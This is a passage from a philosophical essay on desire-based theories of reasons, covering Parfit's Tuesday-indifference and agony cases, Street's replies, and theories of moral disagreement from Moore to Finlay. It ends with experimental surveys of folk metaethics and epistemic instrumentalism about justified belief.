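*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) quotes another of Parfit's cases, in which a man cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But beforehand, he would always rather suffer greatly on a Tuesday than have the mildest pain on any other day. Nothing explains this indifference, which Parfit calls "a bare fact".

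Parfit thought the man's preference irrational because it draws an arbitrary distinction. But the timing of a pain can sometimes matter. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) imagines waking up in hospital, unsure which of two patients he is. One had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday and was given a drug that erased the memory. The other will have one hour of it later today. Parfit would much rather be the first patient, and he thinks most people would share this preference and wouldn't call it irrational.

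Parfit (1995) compares the Tuesday man with people who put off an ordeal although they know the delay will make it worse. He says that delaying the ordeal won't make it any less painful at the time, or any less theirs. But the same is true of a past ordeal, so this can't fully explain what is wrong with ignoring Tuesdays.

The case is a problem for versions of the desire-based view that correct desires only by adding information, since the man already knows how bad the pain will be. Michael Smith thought that a version that also requires coherence could handle it, because the man's desires would be more unified if he dropped the exception. Parfit replied that an exception is arbitrary only if there is no reason to make it. To criticise the man, one has to say that a pain's being milder is a reason to mind it less but its being on a Tuesday is not. Desire-based theorists deny that facts about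 pain give people reasons of this kind.

Parfit seems right that coherence isn't enough. Someone who likes every flavour of ice cream except pistachio also makes an exception, but her tastes aren't incoherent. Sobel's principle does better. On Tuesday the man will have a reason to escape the pain, so he has a reason to avoid it beforehand.

### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street thinks desire-based theorists can accept that the Tuesday man has no reason to avoid the pain. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that this sounds absurd only because people haven't imagined him properly, and considers two ways of filling in the story.

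In one version, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is happy to have booked an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he is horrified. On other days he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesdays he tries to undo the plot. It is almost as though a different person took over his body once a week. His behaviour may then seem wrong to us because he is cruel to someone else, rather than because he is irrational about himself.

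In the other, his attitude stays the same all week. Street calls this man Indy and suggests that some strange evolutionary history made him this way. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is calmly detached from it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so he doesn't suffer as he would on a Wednesday. Once we picture this, scheduling his painful operations for Tuesdays no longer seems foolish.

But Indy may simply be avoiding suffering, as anybody would. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* proposes a test in which Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine would produce the Tuesday suffering and also make him believe it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, his choice seems as strange as ever.

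This is a convincing reply about Indy, but Indy is not quite Parfit's man, who minds pain in the normal way when he feels it on a Tuesday. Street's other version is closer to Parfit's description and makes the case less clear. But the man will still be the one on the operating table, and most people would think that gives him a reason to cancel the operation.

### All or none

In the agony argument, someone lacks a desire. Parfit's "all or none" argument is about people who have the wrong ones. Behrends (2016), in *Normative Source and Extensional Adequacy*, quotes it in full, and it comes to this:

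1. If desires give people reasons, all that matters is whether an act would fulfil what they want for its own sake after ideal deliberation. It makes no difference what they want.
2. So either all such desires give reasons or none do.
3. If all of them did, someone could have a decisive reason to cause herself agony for its own sake, or to waste her life.
4. Nobody could have such a reason.
5. So no desire gives anyone a reason.

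Parfit imagines a person who wants to be in agony for its own sake, not for sexual pleasure or as punishment for her sins. The agony would not frustrate any of her other desires. Her case challenges Schroeder's claim that a desire is enough to give someone a reason. Even on his account of the weight of reasons, if she has a reason to cause the agony and no reason against it, she ought to cause it.

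Behrends makes a small correction to the argument. If he wants to visit Seattle but is locked in a cell and can do nothing to get there, his desire gives him no reason to act. So the argument should say that all such desires *could* give reasons, or that none could. The correction doesn't help the desire-based theorist, because the person who wants agony can easily get it.

Three other well-known cases put pressure on the view in different places.

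Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He isn't interested in music, news or anything else he might hear. If a desire is just a disposition to act, he wants to turn on radios, but it is hard to see how that gives him any reason to do it. The case is a problem for views that accept this account of desire and also claim that a desire is enough for a reason. A defender of desire-based reasons can require more than a disposition, such as that the man values turning on radios or identifies with his urge to do it. He would then be more like an eccentric hobbyist, and it would be less odd to say that he has a reason.

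John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that a life organised around this would be good for him. Since the man may be fully informed, the case applies to idealised versions of the desire-based view as well as simple ones. But he enjoys counting grass, so someone who thinks enjoyment gives people reasons regardless of their desires can agree that he has some reason to do it. The views differ only on whether he has *more* reason to do something better with his life.

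Allan Gibbard imagines a Caligula who wants other people to suffer, enjoys their suffering, and is perfectly consistent and well informed. On a desire-based view, he seems to have a reason to torture people and perhaps no reason to stop. This problem arises for every version that bases reasons only on the agent's own desires, actual or informed, and Sobel's principle doesn't help if Caligula will never regret anything. Smith's theory avoids the problem if all fully rational people would want him to stop, and so does Harsanyi's if impartial preferences determine what reasons he has. But many desire-based theorists accept this conclusion about Caligula. They say, as Williams did, that we can call such a man cruel and try to stop him without claiming that he is ignoring a reason. Parfit's cases about agony are harder to answer this way, because nearly everyone is more certain that people have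 reasons to avoid agony than that they all have reasons to be moral.

### Reasons that any desire would support

Schroeder holds that practically any desire supports certain reasons, and he can apply this idea to agony. Agony tends to get in the way of whatever else a person is trying to do, so almost anyone who wants anything at all would have a reason to avoid it. This explains well why actual people have such reasons. It fails for the person who wants agony for its own sake, since by stipulation agony would not interfere with any of her other aims. Behrends points out that a theory of reasons is supposed to be true of every possible person, not just actual people.

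Schroeder has since shown some sympathy for David Velleman's idea that being an agent requires certain desires. If so, anyone who lacked them would have no reasons of any kind and could not be a counterexample. Behrends replies that these desires have to be very general, such as a desire to understand oneself. Giving the agony-seeker that desire seems to make the problem worse, because she will make more sense to herself if she does what she cares about most.

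A defender might appeal instead to the dislike she will feel when the pain starts. Behrends doubts that this gives her a reason not to start it, though on Sobel's principle it would. He also has a case that doesn't involve pain. Beatrice, who is consistent and fully informed, prefers a very thin body to one large enough to keep her alive. Both Behrends and Street stress that she is unlike actual people with anorexia. Street accepts that Beatrice has most reason to starve, and thinks that after long conversations with such a person, we might come to see her as we see a mountaineer who knowingly risks death to reach the summit of K2.

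Behrends answers that the mountaineer only risks death, while Beatrice is certain to die, and that reaching the summit is an achievement. We might also stop arguing with Beatrice without believing she is right. He thinks she and a climber who was certain to die would both be making a mistake, though perhaps one that neither could see.

He doesn't accept Parfit's conclusion. Suppose that Beatrice is going to die anyway and can choose between starving and another death that is just as bad. Her preference now seems to give her some reason to choose starvation. So perhaps some reasons, but not all, come from desires. On this hybrid view, the agony-seeker has a reason to cause the agony because she wants it, and a weightier reason not to because agony is bad. Every informed desire can then give a reason even if no terrible desire gives a decisive one, so the third step of Parfit's argument is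 false.

This reply to the all-or-none argument seems right, but it doesn't save the desire-based view, which says that *all* reasons depend on desires. The hybrid view also needs to explain why the reason against agony is always weightier. Behrends says that if an account of weight gave the wrong answer here, that alone would be enough to make it unacceptable. This is a fair test of such an account, but it doesn't explain why the reason against agony is always weightier.

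### Are the verdicts evidence?

Behrends thinks Parfit can say that the woman has a reason to avoid agony without assuming what he has to prove, because someone can be confident of this without a theory of where reasons come from. Desire-based theorists rely on such judgments too, as Williams did in the petrol case, so they can't refuse to consider the odd verdicts their theory gives in other cases.

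Judgments about imaginary people can still mislead. The descriptions rule out nearly everything that normally goes with indifference to pain, such as not really believing that the pain will happen, and readers may assume some of it anyway without noticing. Parfit himself warned that the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational to do what one knows will be worse for oneself, can't be justified by intuitions that two thousand years of teaching may have produced. His warning applies less to the agony argument, which needs only the much weaker claim that people have *some* reason to avoid agony. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, also says that moral thinking should use both particular cases and general principles. If thinking about reasons should do the same, a desire-based theorist can accept a few strange verdicts in return for a simple theory that explains a great deal.

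Desire-based theorists can explain why even someone with no desire to avoid future agony seems to have a reason to avoid it. According to Shemmer, Street's explanation is that nearly everyone has such a reason, because nearly everyone wants to avoid future agony or has some more general desire, such as to be happy later, and people wrongly extend this to the rare person who has no such desire. Opponents of desire-based theories can explain why desires seem to give reasons by pointing to the enjoyment that usually comes with getting what one wants, as some of them do to explain Ronnie's reason to go to the party.

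Neither explanation shows that the intuition it explains is false. If people were only overgeneralising, they should lose confidence once they had the unusual person clearly in mind. Street thinks they do, but the case of the machine that hides what day it is suggests that many won't. Shemmer thinks the intuitions are mixed anyway, because people give their future reasons very different weights and don't regard each other as irrational. This is better evidence that the weights vary than that some people have no reason at all to avoid agony. Many people will see the hiker without a rope as foolish, not just as someone with unusual priorities.

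### A word or a reason?

Sobel takes the agony argument to be about what gives people reasons, not about what the word "reason" means or what being a reason consists in. Parfit sometimes complained that writers such as Williams and Brandt were offering disguised definitions. If "she has a reason" just meant "it would serve her informed desires", anyone who said that the woman has no reason to avoid agony would only be repeating that she doesn't want to avoid it.

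The cases are evidence against that definition, even if Street is right about all of them. People who understand the word "reason" say that the Tuesday man has a reason to cancel his operation, and they don't seem to be contradicting themselves. They may be mistaken, but the definition implies that they are confused about a word they use every day. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people can fail to notice what follows from the meanings of their own words.

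A claim about what reasons are, or about what gives people reasons, is harder to refute, because a critic needs the verdict to be *true* and not just coherent. If it is true, one possible person is enough to refute the claim, even if that person doesn't exist, since these claims are supposed to hold for everyone who could exist. A more modest theory, which said only that the reasons of actual human beings all depend on their desires, would not be refuted if no actual human being were like that.

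The verdict can also be correct even if no truths about reasons are independent of preferences. An expressivist who says that the Tuesday man has a reason to cancel his operation may be expressing her own preference that people in his position avoid the pain, and his indifference doesn't undermine her claim. Finlay can say that cancelling the operation would serve the end of sparing the man agony, whether or not he cares about that end. Parfit would answer that the man has a reason regardless of the speaker's preferences or the end she has in mind, but the example alone doesn't show this.

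## What people disagree about when they disagree about what ought to be done

Many people think the Tuesday man has a reason to cancel his operation, and Street thinks he may have none. They seem to disagree, and an account of normative words has to explain what they disagree about. This is easy on the preference-independent view, because one side believes something the other thinks is false. It is harder if both sides are reporting or voicing preferences.

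### Two true reports

Suppose Ann says "Mara ought to repay" and Ben says "No, she ought not to". According to speaker subjectivism, Ann has said that she approves of Mara's repaying, and Ben has said that he disapproves. Both are probably right about their own attitudes, so they seem to have nothing to disagree about.

G. E. Moore gave the classic version of this objection in *The Objectivity of Moral Judgements*, a chapter of his *Ethics* (1912). If one man says he likes sugar and another says he doesn't, neither denies what the other said. If people who call an action right were only reporting their feelings, they could never disagree about whether an action is right. Moore thought it obvious that people sometimes do disagree about this, and he called the objection fatal.

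Someone who calls an action right might mean that her society generally approves of it. Two members of the same society could then disagree about whether an action is right, but people from different societies still could not. Moore pointed out, however, that a person may know that her society disapproves of an action and still think it right. He also considered the view that she means only that at least one person approves of it, but she may be sure that someone does and still wonder whether the action is right.

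Moore had another, weaker argument. He thought that speaker subjectivism makes the same action both right and wrong, since Ann's approval is enough to make it right and Ben's disapproval is enough to make it wrong. But a speaker subjectivist can reply that nobody could truly call the action both, because Ann, for example, would then be saying that she both approves and disapproves of it. Similarly, the two men's remarks about sugar can both be true, but neither man could truly say "I like sugar and I don't".

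The sugar argument is directed only at a claim about meaning. Moore allowed that people may never judge an action right without having a certain feeling towards it. He even allowed that every action someone feels this way about might in fact be right. He denied only that people who call an action right are merely saying that they have the feeling.

### The cinema or the symphony

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson accepted that people must be able to disagree about what is good, but denied that all disagreement is like disagreement in science, where one person believes something and another disbelieves it. People can also disagree "in interest", which is roughly what later writers call disagreement in attitude. This happens when one person favours something, another is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is.

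In Stevenson's example, one person says "Let's go to a cinema to-night" and the other wants to go to the symphony. Neither has said anything true or false, yet in an ordinary sense they disagree about where to go. They can give each other reasons. One mentions that Greta Garbo is in the film, hoping that the other admires her, and the other replies that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. He thought that moral arguments work in much the same way. Facts are relevant because people's attitudes often depend on their beliefs, and people who come to share beliefs often come to share attitudes.

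People can agree on the facts and still disagree about what ought to be done. Stevenson imagined two people arguing about whether a public dole would be good. Even if they knew all its consequences, one might favour it because he is sympathetic and the other oppose it because he is cold, or they might disagree because one is poor and the other rich. Stevenson thought no rational method could then settle the matter, though the sympathetic man could still bring his opponent to share his sympathy by movingly describing the sufferings of the poor.

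Stevenson used this account to defend his own view, but speaker subjectivists can use it too. If Ann reports that she approves of Mara's repaying and Ben reports that he disapproves, their reports are compatible but their attitudes conflict. So speaker subjectivists can say, despite Moore's argument, that Ann and Ben disagree. But the argument does show that they have to deny that Ben's "No" contradicts what Ann said, which is still a serious difficulty.

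### Different dinners

People can have different preferences without disagreeing. If Ann is having Mexican food at home tonight and Ben is having Thai food in another city, their tastes differ, but they have nothing to dispute. Evers considers a similar case, in which one person prefers a biscuit and another prefers a chocolate, and replies that these preferences concern different acts, because each person's preference is about their own eating.

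If Ann and Ben are going to dinner together, however, their preferences conflict. Finlay, in *Disagreement Lost and Found*, explains that Ann then prefers that *they both* have Mexican food and Ben prefers that they both have Thai, so the conflict is between these preferences rather than between their tastes in food. Only one of them can get what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, people who think moral convictions are desires can understand moral disagreement in this way, as a case of desires that cannot all be satisfied.

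That condition is probably too weak. Two runners who each want to win the same race have desires that can't both be satisfied, but they are rivals who may agree about everything, including that each of them ought to try. *Disagreement without belief* (Shemmer 2021) argues that people can disagree with attitudes that are not beliefs, but that disagreement is itself normative. Roughly, two people disagree only if a shared project gives one of them a reason to change their attitude. This gets both cases right, because Ann and Ben have the project of eating together, while the runners have no project that requires either of them to stop wanting to win. However, someone who wants to explain all normative words by preferences can't assume without further explanation that one of them has a reason to change, because "reason" is itself a normative word.

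Stevenson's condition for disagreement, that neither person is content to leave the other's attitude alone, is too strong for moral cases. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong disagrees with an ancient Roman who approved of it, although she can't change his mind and they have no decision to make together. Finlay drops the condition for this kind of disagreement and requires only that the two people have conflicting attitudes to the same thing.

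Even then, the dinner differs somewhat from a moral dispute. If Ann says "I like Mexican", Ben can perhaps answer "No, I like Thai", but not "That's false, I like Thai". If she says "Mara ought to repay", it seems much more natural for Ben to answer "That's false". So conflicting preferences can be a real disagreement, but they do not by themselves explain why people talk about moral disagreements in this way.

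### The missionary and the cannibals

Hare's story about missionaries and cannibals tests whether a moral word keeps its meaning when people apply it to different things. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) recounts the story. A missionary lands on a remote island where the cannibals, like him, use "good" as a general word of praise for people and actions, but they apply it to quite different people. In Hare's version, the missionary praises the meek and gentle, and the cannibals praise people who are bold and collect a lot of scalps.

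Hare imagined a missionary who calls people "good" for being meek and gentle, among cannibals who call people "good" for being bold and collecting many scalps. If the word meant these different qualities, they would have nothing to argue about, since each side could accept that the other's statements were true. Hare thought that they would plainly be disagreeing. He concluded that "good" means the same for all of them because they all use it to commend, and that the qualities they commend are not what the word means.

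This is a good objection to defining "good" by a list of the qualities that a community admires. But Hare's argument moves from "they disagree" to "they mean the same thing by the word", and Stevenson's cinema example shows why that step is doubtful. The missionary opposes collecting scalps and the cannibals favour it. Their attitudes would conflict whatever their words meant, as they would if the two sides had no language in common. (Plunkett and Sundell add that people can also use a word in different senses while disputing how to use it.)

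### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar argument in the early 1990s against naturalists such as Boyd. Boyd held that "good" refers to whatever natural property has regulated people's use of the word over time, much as "water" refers to H2O.

Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. If a visitor from Earth said "Water is H2O" and a local said "No, water is XYZ", they would not really disagree. Once they understood the chemistry, they would see that they were using "water" for different liquids.

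On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "ought" much as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise each other. Suppose our use of these words responds to which acts have the best consequences, but theirs responds to which acts fulfil certain duties, whatever the consequences. If Boyd's approach is correct, the words refer to different properties on the two planets. When a visitor from Earth says that Mara ought to keep the money and a local says that she ought to repay it, they would then be talking past each other, as they were about water. But Horgan and Timmons think the two speakers would clearly be disagreeing about what Mara ought to do.

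The same argument threatens some reductions to preferences. Suppose "ought" refers to what *we* would favour if we were fully informed, and people on Moral Twin Earth would favour something else. Their word then refers to something else too, so again there is no contradiction. Expressivists avoid this problem because they can explain the disagreement between the visitor and the local as a conflict of attitudes. Non-naturalists can say that both words refer to the same irreducible property, but they then need to explain how two communities with such different habits both came to refer to it.

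Janice Dowell objects to relying on intuitions about Moral Twin Earth at all. English speakers' judgments about how English words apply are good evidence of what those words mean, because the speakers know the language. But nobody has learned the language of Moral Twin Earth, and knowing English doesn't make philosophers reliable judges of whether its word "ought" means the same as ours. Putnam's case avoids this problem because a reader only has to judge whether the English word "water" applies to XYZ.

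Translators match words across languages by studying how speakers behave and adopting some view of what matters to a translation. Their practice therefore can't settle whether two words mean the same thing because both are used to guide action, which is what Hare and Boyd dispute. Dowell seems right that an immediate reaction to the story can't settle it either. Her objection helps less with a dispute between two English speakers like Ann and Ben, whose standards may differ as much as those of the two planets.

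### Recommending different things

Contextualists think that speakers can say different things with the same "ought" sentence, because the relevant standard or end depends on the context. Finlay's end-relational theory is one version of this view. Björkholm (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, illustrates a problem for contextualists with a conservative and a progressive who argue about abortion. If the two use "wrong" to refer to different properties, they seem unable to disagree about whether abortion is wrong.

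Contextualists can say that in many moral disputes, people share a standard and disagree about the facts or about what the standard requires. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, add that people tend to assume they share standards, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other even when they don't. As Evers quotes them, they think our sense of contradiction is much weaker when the standards are strikingly different, as with a New Guinean headhunter before contact with outsiders. Evers objects that people who argue about liberty and public safety often know that they agree on what matters but weigh those things differently, and they still think of themselves as disagreeing.

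Finlay's main answer is that people disagree in what they recommend. When Ann says that Mara ought to repay, she conveys that she is in favour of it, and when Ben denies this, he conveys that he is against it. Their attitudes conflict even though their statements about ends are compatible. This resembles expressivism, except that for Finlay the attitude is not part of what the sentence means. In *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, he argues that his account has an advantage over Gibbard's theory because it avoids the problem with negation. On his account, "ought" sentences make ordinary statements, so "not" can work in them as it does anywhere else.

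The account also explains agreement. Suppose Ann thinks Mara ought to repay because promises matter, and Carl thinks so because repaying will make people happier. They agree that she ought to repay. If the meaning of "ought" depends on each speaker's standards, they haven't made the same statement, but they favour the same act. Finlay thinks people on both sides of the debate have largely overlooked this kind of case.

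Björnsson and Finlay also try to explain why people judge other people's moral claims by their own standards. In their view, people who deliberate about what to do aim to promote certain values, not to settle whether statements are true. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn thinks it is wrong not to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He may be correct about what his standards require, but people who discuss the case almost never care about that. They want to know what to do in circumstances like his, so they assess his judgment as though it were about their own standards.

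This is a plausible account of what interests people, but it doesn't fully explain why they say "That's false". Björnsson and Finlay suggested in 2010 that Ben's "That's false" is directed at what Ann's sentence would mean if *he* said it. But suppose Ann says "I prefer that we have Mexican for dinner". Ben can't reply "That's false" on the grounds that the sentence would be false if he said it. Robin McKenna's *Disagreeing about 'Ought'* (2014) argues more generally that Björnsson and Finlay can't explain how "ought" behaves when people report disagreements.

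Finlay no longer relies on that suggestion alone. He now adds that speakers don't realise that "ought" sentences depend on context, whereas everybody knows this about "I". Since Ann and Ben really do disagree, and both have made statements, they naturally assume that their statements contradict each other. This explains the difference between the two conversations. But it also implies that many competent speakers are wrong about something as basic as whether they are contradicting each other. Finlay points out that philosophers have argued about contextualism for a century, so the matter can't be obvious to speakers. That is fair, but an opponent will say that a theory on which Ann and Ben do contradict each other needs no such explanation.

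### What ordinary speakers say

Moore relied on his own sense of what people mean, and psychologists have since tested whether other people share it. The best-known early study is Goodwin and Darley's *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008). In their first experiment, 50 Princeton undergraduates rated how strongly they agreed with each of 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then told each student that somebody else disagreed with him or her about five of the statements. The students could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, that they themselves might be mistaken, or something else.

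A student scored 3 for calling a statement true or false and treating the disagreement as one in which somebody was mistaken, 2 for doing only one of these, and 1 for doing neither. A second experiment, with 71 undergraduates and five students from a theological seminary, replaced the question about truth and opinion with "can there be a correct answer as to whether this statement is true?". The average scores were as follows:

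| Kind of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

The students treated ethical statements almost like factual ones. Half of the responses about ethics in the first experiment, and 70 per cent in the second, received the highest score. Only 11 of 100 responses in the first experiment and 12 of 152 in the second fitted speaker subjectivism, the view that a moral claim can be true even though someone who rejects it need not be mistaken.

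Answers differed widely between issues, which the averages do not show. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of students called it true that robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is morally bad, but only 2 per cent called a statement about abortion true, and 8 per cent one about assisted death. Most students agreed with these statements, so indecision does not explain the low figures. The second part of the experiment used ethical statements on which each student had a strong view, and this probably favoured cases like robbery.

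It is also unclear what "correct answer" meant to the students. In the second experiment, 83 per cent thought there could be a correct answer about driving on the left, and 86 per cent about a red light. On average, more of them thought this about conventions (64 per cent) than about ethics (53 per cent). Nobody thinks the rule about which side to drive on holds independently of human arrangements, so someone can think a question has a correct answer without thinking the answer is independent of people's attitudes.

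Later work found less agreement. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes a study in which two characters, John and Fred, held opposite opinions about whether an act was morally bad. Participants had to say whether one of the two must be wrong. No overwhelming majority said yes, and people who scored higher on openness to experience were more likely to think that neither had to be wrong.

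Jordan Theriault and colleagues reported in 2017 that people rated moral claims as more like preferences than like facts. In brain scans, moral claims and preferences produced similar activity in a region that people use to think about other minds. The ratings are better evidence than the scans, because most moral claims are about people harming or helping each other and so would make anyone think about minds, whatever "wrong" means.

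Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) found that participants were more willing to say that neither party had to be wrong if one of them came from a remote culture or another planet. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe then asked about disagreement and error separately. According to Finlay, people judged that such parties really disagreed, and that "no" was an appropriate response, even where they thought that neither need be wrong. This supports Stevenson and the contextualists against Moore, who assumed that real disagreement requires one person to deny what the other asserts. But many participants were not reluctant to call one party wrong.

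Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, suspected a simpler explanation for the results about distant cultures: if an alien doesn't understand that an action is harmful, there may be no real moral disagreement. They varied whether the alien could understand this, and found high rates of objectivism with the changed design. Answers also depended on whether people saw the action as unjust.

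Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright (2020) thought that earlier studies had given people too few options and too little help understanding them. They used more careful measures, which also covered views such as cultural relativism. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends partly on a person's own moral beliefs and partly on their culture's.

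### Did they understand the question?

Lance Bush and David Moss argued in 2020 that most participants don't interpret such questions as researchers intend. When asked whether both sides could be right, participants may answer whether reasonable people differ, or whether the two sides have the same situation in mind. In Goodwin and Darley's study, one student suggested that someone who disagreed about opening gunfire on a crowded street was thinking of police trying to catch a criminal. Goodwin and Darley knew of this problem and left out seven of 102 responses for reasons like this, but they could do so only when a misunderstanding showed in what the student wrote.

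The word "mistaken" can also be ambiguous. Gunnar Björnsson's *Significance of Disagreement* points out that judging successfully may differ from judging truly. Someone who says that neither John nor Fred is mistaken may mean that each has thought about the question properly, and still believe that Fred's conclusion is false.

*Exploring Metaethical Commitments* reports that answers vary considerably with the moral claim and with whether the people who disagree are similar to each other. It describes a later study in which Goodwin and Darley found that people treated moral claims as more objective when they thought more people agreed with them. This may explain the low figures for abortion. People who say "That's an opinion" may mean that the truth depends on attitudes, or they may be politely acknowledging that the subject is controversial.

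Moss (2025), in *Signaling intolerance*, complains that researchers use "objectivism", "relativism" and similar terms inconsistently, giving one position several names or several positions the same name. The title suggests the further difficulty that people may choose an answer partly for the impression it makes, because saying that an opponent must be wrong can come across as intolerant.

Professional philosophers know what the options are. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered, about 62 per cent favoured moral realism and 26 per cent anti-realism. About 69 per cent favoured cognitivism about moral judgment and 21 per cent non-cognitivism. On a more detailed question, about 11 per cent chose expressivism and 5 per cent error theory. Contextualism about moral words seems to be less popular still. Finlay estimated from an informal poll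 of the audience at a 2016 metaethics workshop that fewer than 5 per cent had any sympathy for it. These figures are some evidence about the arguments, because they show which ones philosophers find persuasive, but they are not evidence of what other people mean.

### What usage can settle

Findings about how people use words are most directly relevant to claims about what those words mean. If "Robbing a bank is wrong" meant "I disapprove of robbing a bank", people who understand it should respond to disagreement about robbery roughly as they respond to disagreement about singers. Goodwin and Darley's students didn't respond this way, which is evidence against speaker subjectivism. It isn't conclusive, since Finlay may be right that people don't always notice how their own words work.

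The judgment that somebody must be wrong is much weaker evidence for the preference-independent view. An expressivist who disapproves of robbery will also call someone who defends it mistaken. So will Smith, who thinks all fully rational people would share a desire that nobody rob banks, and so will a contextualist who assumes both speakers have the same standard. To decide between these views, researchers would have to ask something more specific than whether somebody must be wrong, and the more specific the question, the less likely people are to have a view about it before they are asked.

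How people use moral language can't show what makes moral claims true. People long spoke as if two events either happened at the same time or didn't, until physicists discovered that simultaneity depends on the frame of reference. Most of what they had said was still correct for everyday purposes. The truth of moral claims could likewise depend on preferences even if nobody who makes them thinks so. And if everyone gave relativist answers, they could all be overlooking a moral truth that doesn't depend on their preferences.

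Most of these studies also measure judgments about whether an act is morally bad or wrong, and few measure judgments about "ought", "reason" or "justified". Someone who says that neither side is mistaken in a dispute about assisted death may answer differently if the dispute is about whether the evidence justifies believing that a patient will recover.

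## Whether "justified belief" can be explained by preferences

Suppose Daniel is seriously ill and knows that only 10% of patients with his illness recover. Patients who are convinced they will recover do slightly better, so if he could convince himself, his chance would rise to 15%. It would be better for him to believe that he will recover. But his evidence is against it, and the belief would probably be false even if he held it.

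The belief would be useful to Daniel, but it would lack *epistemic* justification. That depends on how well a person's evidence supports her belief (or, some philosophers say, on whether she formed it reliably), not on what she would gain by believing it. A friend who tells Daniel he ought to believe he'll get better may be giving good practical advice, and a doctor who says the belief would be unjustified doesn't contradict the friend. So "justified" can't simply mean that having the belief would satisfy the believer's preferences. Anyone who wants to explain justification by preferences has to appeal to a narrower preference or to the preferences of someone other than the believer.

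### The aim of having true beliefs

Epistemic instrumentalists think that a belief is justified when forming it serves the believer's aims, and they usually have in mind the aim of having true beliefs. Richard Foley held in 1987 roughly that a belief is rational for a person if, on careful reflection, she would think it an effective means to having true beliefs and not having false ones. The aim needs both parts because a person could have every true belief by believing everything, or avoid every false one by believing nothing.

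Foley also limited the aim to having true beliefs *now*, and Daniel's case shows why. If Daniel survives, he will have decades to learn things, so believing that he will recover may be his best means to having many true beliefs in the long run, but that doesn't make the belief justified.

Hilary Kornblith thinks people have reason to seek true beliefs because they need them to get whatever else they want. He doesn't assume that everyone wants true beliefs for their own sake.

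Instrumentalism is attractive partly because it needs only the relation between means and ends, and so treats reasons for belief like reasons for action. Cowie gives another argument for it in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*. Believing what the evidence supports is useful, and people also have reasons to do it. An instrumentalist can say that people have these reasons because believing this way is useful. Cowie thinks everyone else has to treat the match as an embarrassing coincidence.

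An opponent can reply that evidence points to the truth, and that people who believe the truth are better at getting what they want. This explains why justified beliefs tend to be useful, but not why there should also be a reason to have them that doesn't depend on their usefulness. Cowie's argument therefore has some force against philosophers who believe in such reasons.

### Things people don't care about or would rather not know

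Thomas Kelly gave the best-known objection to instrumentalism in 2003, which Müller and Díaz (2025) quote at length in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*. Kelly doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and he has no other goal that a true belief about this would serve. But if he stumbled upon strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have strong reasons to believe it. He thinks they would be the same reasons he would have if he had looked for the evidence because he wanted to know.

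People can also have justified beliefs that they would prefer not to have. Hannon and Woodard adapt a case of this kind in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch it after work. A colleague shouts to him that he always said Lucia would die. Max badly wants not to know this, but he has excellent evidence that Lucia dies and would be justified in believing it.

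These cases resemble Parfit's agony argument, because in both a person seems to have a reason that doesn't come from any of her desires. But it is harder to deny that Max has such a reason. Street could at least try to make indifference to agony on Tuesdays seem reasonable, whereas hardly anyone would say that what the colleague shouted is weaker evidence because Max wanted a surprise.

### Is there always some aim that the belief would serve?

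*Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* offers a counterexample to the view that true belief is always worth something, even to people who don't think they want it. It denies that the world is any better if someone believes truly that a ball of dust on their floor last Tuesday was two inches long. It adds that the value of truth would give people only very weak reasons to believe particular things. That is a serious problem in Max's case, because if his reason to believe that Lucia dies came from the slight value of one more true belief, his wish to enjoy the episode would easily outweigh it. That wish might outweigh any reason to *find out* how the series ends, but it doesn't make his belief any less justified.

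Kornblith himself answers that true beliefs help with nearly any aim. Someone choosing between two toasters has to work out what would follow from buying each, and will choose better with true beliefs, whatever she wants from a toaster. Schroeder's argument about Mary's shoes extends this to remote matters, but as McPherson's case of the lost keys showed, false beliefs can help in roundabout ways too. Hannon and Woodard object that many truths have no bearing on anything a person cares about. They imagine someone who decides, without any evidence, that Central Park contains exactly 1,765,920 blades of grass. His belief is plainly unjustified, and we can say so without connecting the grass to his plans.

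An instrumentalist might say that the general *policy* of believing what the evidence supports serves people's aims, even if some of the resulting beliefs are useless or harmful. This view fits the cases better, but Hannon and Woodard compare it to saying that a person has a reason to follow a usually reliable map even when she has good reason to think it will mislead her this time. If Daniel knows that he would do better to make one exception to the policy, its general usefulness doesn't explain why the exception would be unjustified.

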